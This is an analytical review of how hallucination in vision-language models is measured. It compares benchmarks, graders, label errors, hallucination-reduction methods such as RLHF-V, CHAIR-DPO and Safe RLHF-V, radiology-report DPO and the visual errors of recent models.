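| Object HalBench | Detailed descriptions of 300 photographs | ChatGPT lists the objects mentioned, and a program checks them against image labels | Covers only 80 kinds of object |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 open-ended questions | GPT-4 compares each answer with a human answer and a list of objects | The grader can't see the image |
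| MHumanEval | 146 samples from the two tests above | People mark the errors | Small, and needs new annotation for every model |
| AMBER | More than 15,000 samples, with descriptions and yes/no questions | A program checks responses against annotations | Checks descriptions only for objects |

Object HalBench takes its labels from COCO, which lists clocks but not mirrors, so it counts an invented clock as a hallucination but not an invented mirror. It also doesn't count errors in colour, number or position.

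For MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues wrote 12 questions for each of eight types, such as counting, spatial relations and questions about absent objects. They chose questions that made the original 13B LLaVA hallucinate, so hallucination rates on the benchmark are probably higher than in everyday use. The same questions make up two-thirds of MHumanEval. MHumanEval has only 146 samples, so RLHF-V's measured hallucination rate of 55.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 64%.

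AMBER is much larger and measures coverage as well as hallucination. However, Sun and colleagues found that a model's answers to yes/no questions sometimes contradict its detailed descriptions, so good results on one part of AMBER don't guarantee good results on the other.

### Can GPT-4 grade answers about images it can't see?

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an MMHal-Bench answer contained a hallucination. But in the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable on the same benchmark because the text it receives about each image is incomplete, so they had people judge the answers.

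Both findings could be right. The 94% figure comes from two models' answers, and one of them was the LLaVA model that had failed these questions when they were being designed. By GPT-4's count, 84% of that model's answers contained a hallucination. A grader that found a hallucination in every one of those answers would have agreed with people about most of them. Grading is harder when a better model mentions details that the reference text neither confirms nor rules out.

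Four models have published rates from both human graders and GPT-4. The human rates come from the RLHF-V paper, and the GPT-4 rates come from the later RLAIF-V paper by Yu and colleagues.

| Model | Hallucination rate according to GPT-4 | Hallucination rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| RLHF-V | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 38.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4V | 28.1% | 31.3% |

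The human and GPT-4 graders differ by at most three responses for three of the models, but by 13 for Qwen-VL-Chat. People found RLHF-V and Qwen-VL-Chat equally prone to hallucination, while GPT-4 rated Qwen-VL-Chat much better. The two papers may have tested different samples of each model's answers, which could explain some of the disagreement.

Some evaluations still use graders that can't see the image. *DreamRealm*, from November 2026, evaluates on AMBER, MMHal-Bench and Object HalBench, and sends only text to Qwen3.8-flash wherever a test needs a model as judge. A newer judge may reason better about the reference text, but it can't recover details that the text leaves out.

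A small human check can show whether an automatic grader is good enough. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether false premises lead models to hallucinate, includes an audit of 200 samples. People agreed with the AI grader on 95.5% of responses overall and on at least 92% in each of the four tasks. Those tasks concern whether particular objects are present, which is easier to judge from text than the accuracy of a long description.

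### Some apparent hallucinations are labelling errors

Object HalBench and POPE both depend on COCO's labels. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked the 500 images in POPE with two human labellers. Of the objects that COCO lists as present, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous. Some of these errors were confusions between similar things, such as a scooter and a motorcycle. Of the objects POPE treats as absent, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous. The missed objects were typically hard to see, such as people behind glass.

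Correcting POPE's labels changed the models' ranking. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models on the benchmark's main score, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model answers "yes" less often, and many of the original "yes" labels were wrong.

Object HalBench could also penalise thorough descriptions because some visible objects are unlabelled. Among randomly chosen objects that COCO doesn't list for an image, 0.3% were visible. Each image has up to 77 such kinds of object, which implies roughly one unlabelled object for every four images. A model that correctly mentioned everything visible could therefore have a response-level hallucination rate of about 20% without making a mistake. This estimate is rough, since 0.3% of the 1,500 questions is only about five. Most models also leave out the small background objects that labellers miss. Still, a model's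 very low rate on this test may partly reflect that it mentions only obvious objects.

Labelling errors matter more as models improve, because they account for more of the remaining disagreements between models and labels. *SpecLook* (2026) introduces a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image. By POPE's original labels, 234 of these quick answers were wrong. By the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and another 41 were excluded as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors.

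Researchers can also check whether a question requires the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compares ordinary test results with "blind" results, where the models don't see the image. If models can answer a question blind, their correct answers to it are weak evidence that they can see.

### Fewer errors or fewer statements?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a short or evasive answer can score well on MMHal-Bench, and they recommend using the benchmark together with a test of general quality. AMBER's coverage figure makes such answers easier to detect.

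*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. REVERSE had the lowest response-level hallucination rate on AMBER, reducing it from 35.0% to 10.2%, but coverage fell from 51.7% to 26.9%. The paper's own method, CHAIR-DPO, reduced the hallucination rate to 14.7% with a smaller drop in coverage, to 46.6%.

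The number of false objects is roughly proportional to $ch/(1-h)$, where $c$ is coverage and $h$ is the mention-level hallucination rate. REVERSE lowered $h$ from 7.6% to 4.0% and also reduced coverage, which together cut the number of false objects by about 74%. The drop in coverage alone would have cut it by 48%, so mentioning fewer objects accounts for about two-thirds of REVERSE's improvement by this measure. The same calculation gives about 15% for CHAIR-DPO.

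CHAIR-DPO builds preference pairs by using an object detector and COCO's object names to calculate the mention-level hallucination rate of the model's own answers. Object HalBench uses nearly the same measure and the same object names to test the model. This similarity may partly explain why the response-level hallucination rate fell by 82% on Object HalBench but by 58% on AMBER.

### Do models still expect typical objects?

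Models tend to hallucinate objects that are typical of a scene, as Yu and colleagues found with living rooms. They also tested kitchens, bathrooms and streets. For each type of scene, they compared how often models hallucinated its ten most common objects in images of that scene with how often they did so across all images.

The table averages the results over the four scenes. The last column is a calculation from the paper's figures.

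| Model | All images | Matching scene | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | 9.2 | 42% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3% | 23.5% | 5.2 | 28% |
| Qwen-VL | 21.3% | 26.2% | 5.0 | 23% |
| GPT-4V | 5.7% | 10.8% | 5.0 | 88% |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | 1.7 | 43% |

RLHF-V had the lowest rates and the smallest increase in percentage points. Yu and colleagues conclude that it resists this kind of error better than GPT-4V. Its relative increase, however, was as large as LLaVA-1.5's and larger than LLaVA-RLHF's. This added few errors because RLHF-V rarely hallucinates these objects in any setting.

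The averages also hide large differences between scenes. GPT-4V's rate rose by 11.2 points in living rooms but only 0.4 in streets, where RLHF-V's rate doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%. Each scene result comes from only part of a 300-image set.

### What did not improve in RLHF-V

RLHF-V dates from 2023, and newer models trained on corrections may not share its weaknesses. But its results show that a model can improve greatly on one test and hardly at all on another.

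On LLaVA-Bench, RLHF-V scored higher than Muffin in conversation but 4.4 points lower on detailed description and 6.1 points lower on complex reasoning. GPT-4, which grades the answers, may favour longer ones, so part of the drop could reflect a change in style. The model could also have become less informative, and annotators who only fix false statements wouldn't prevent that.

RLHF-V still hallucinated in 55.5% of its MHumanEval responses, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V, although the two models made object errors about equally often. One reason is that GPT-4V tended to make several mistakes in the same response. Three-quarters of its hallucinations were in the worst 46% of its flawed responses, compared with the worst 65% for RLHF-V.

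RLHF-V also did poorly on AMBER's yes/no questions. The RLAIF-V paper reports an accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 73.5% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B without any feedback training and 79.7% for LLaVA-RLHF. On Object HalBench, where the models describe images, RLHF-V's hallucination rate was less than a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's. The corrections may have taught RLHF-V what to leave out of a description more than how to recognise what is in an image. Muffin's accuracy on the yes/no questions would help test this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

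### Can users tell when a model is unsure?

A model that makes some errors can still be useful if its expressed confidence is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. Hallucination rates don't measure calibration. The instructions that Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT for Object HalBench have no rule for hedged statements, so "there may be a clock" can count the same as "there is a clock".

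Sun and colleagues told their annotators that an honest model should express its uncertainty, so their comparisons could reward appropriate doubt. Corrections could also teach a model to express doubt if annotators changed confident guesses into hedged ones. But RLHF-V's benchmarks don't show whether the model learned to do this when it couldn't see something clearly.

Current models differ widely in how often they hedge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. When Anthropic's models answered a question wrongly, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A second AI judge found less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order. The researchers didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so it isn't clear whether the models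 hedged more when they were wrong.

Poor labels can also make a model's confidence look less informative than it is. *SpecLook* gives each answer a reliability score. In one version of the system, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 80.5% of the time with POPE's original labels and 89.6% of the time with the corrected labels.

### Accurate answers can still be unsafe

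An accurate answer to a dangerous request is still dangerous, and fine-tuning a model for another purpose can weaken earlier safety training. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included RLHF-V among the methods it tested for safety. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers safer than those of the model before training, where 50 means no change.

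| Safety test | RLHF-V on LLaVA-1.5 | RLHF-V on Qwen2-VL | Safe RLHF-V on LLaVA-1.5 | Safe RLHF-V on Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 56.2 | 45.2 | 57.9 | 68.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 68.7 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| SPA-VL | 34.1 | 32.2 | 62.0 | 68.3 |
| VLGuard | 46.2 | 47.7 | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| VLSBench | 31.1 | 39.1 | 61.1 | 60.5 |

RLHF-V made LLaVA-1.5 safer on two tests and less safe on three. It made Qwen2-VL less safe on all five, though only slightly on MM-SafetyBench. It is unclear from the main text whether these models learned from RLHF-V's corrections or from the new safety dataset, so the results are only weak evidence about how corrections affect safety. They do suggest that a method for reducing hallucination won't reliably improve safety.

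Safe RLHF-V treats helpfulness and safety as separate goals. The training data contain one judgement of which response is more helpful and another of which is safer. A reward model learns the first and a cost model learns the second, with positive costs for unsafe responses. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward $J_R$ while trying to keep the average cost $J_C$ below a limit. With that limit set at zero, the objective is

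$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{0\le\lambda\le\lambda_{\max}}\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

$\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises unsafe responses. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls once the model is safe enough. Without the upper bound $\lambda_{\max}$, training could collapse. When the researchers kept $\lambda$ fixed, results depended heavily on its value, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish.

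The method improved both safety and helpfulness on every test. Training for helpfulness alone can reduce safety. After LLaVA-1.5 was trained with DPO on only the helpfulness judgements, GPT-4o rated its answers on BeaverTails-V safer than the original model's 23.5% of the time. Safety was also harder to learn from comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model was 82.2% accurate on helpfulness, while the cost model was only 54.5% accurate on safety. The cost model needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach 79%.

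### Removing false statements from radiology reports

Researchers have tested something close to localised corrections in medicine, where the stakes are high. Models that write reports on chest X-rays often hallucinate references to earlier scans they were not given, for instance by stating that a patient's lungs have worsened. They can learn this from real reports by radiologists, who had the earlier scans and could accurately describe such changes.

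In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 such reports line by line. It kept lines that made no comparison, rewrote comparisons that also described the current scan, and marked the rest for deletion. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". The researchers then trained a model with DPO to prefer the edited reports. One version gave all lines equal weight, another gave unchanged lines half weight, and a third ignored unchanged lines.

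A radiologist or radiology resident also checked reports on 33 cases for errors serious enough to affect a patient's care, without knowing which model had written each report. The table shows the results, along with an automatic count of references to earlier scans in 1,383 cases.

| Training | Lines per report that refer to an earlier scan | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.34 | 64% |
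| Imitation of the edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, half weight on unchanged lines | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, changed lines only | 0.39 | 70% |

DPO removed most of the invented references, even though GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of those in the training data. Training the model to imitate the edited reports hardly helped, which supports the case for showing a model what not to write. But none of the DPO versions reduced the share of reports with a major error. The version with the fewest invented references had major errors in the most reports, 28 of 33, compared with 21 before training. The sample is small, and the version that ignored unchanged lines did better, so this result doesn't establish that extra weight on the edits caused the increase.

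Imitation considerably raised scores on automatic measures of clinical accuracy, whereas DPO left them about the same. Removing one kind of false statement made the reports less misleading, but most still contained errors that could affect treatment.

### What current models still get wrong

Leading models in late 2026 are far more accurate than those of 2023, but visual errors persist. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts in groups of four similar questions, and more than half of the prompts include an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, they succeeded in 86% of groups on average. On the groups that mainly test vision, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%, Gemini 4 Neon 77% and Claude Fable 5.2 62%.

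Mistakes in seeing the image accounted for about 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question without noticing what had changed. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge attributed almost the same share of errors to vision. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so their results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use.

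Longer reasoning helps much less with vision than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of groups it answered consistently from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. If a model misreads the picture at the start, further reasoning may just build on the mistake. The models couldn't run code, so the test doesn't show how much cropping or enlarging the image would help. It also covers only answers to specific questions, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning leads to more or fewer invented details in free descriptions.

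Other recent tests also suggest that many errors come from vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models into three groups. Perception accounted for 53%, inferring what the image doesn't directly show for 41%, and logic for 5%. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which is closer to leaving something out than to making something up.

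The gap can be much wider when a task requires looking at several parts of an image in turn. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Developers have released stronger models since then.

Some errors are also consistent. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a person whose head faces the viewer but whose eyes look to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered three times that the person was looking towards the viewer. *HumanSightBench* doesn't claim to show how common such errors are or what causes them.
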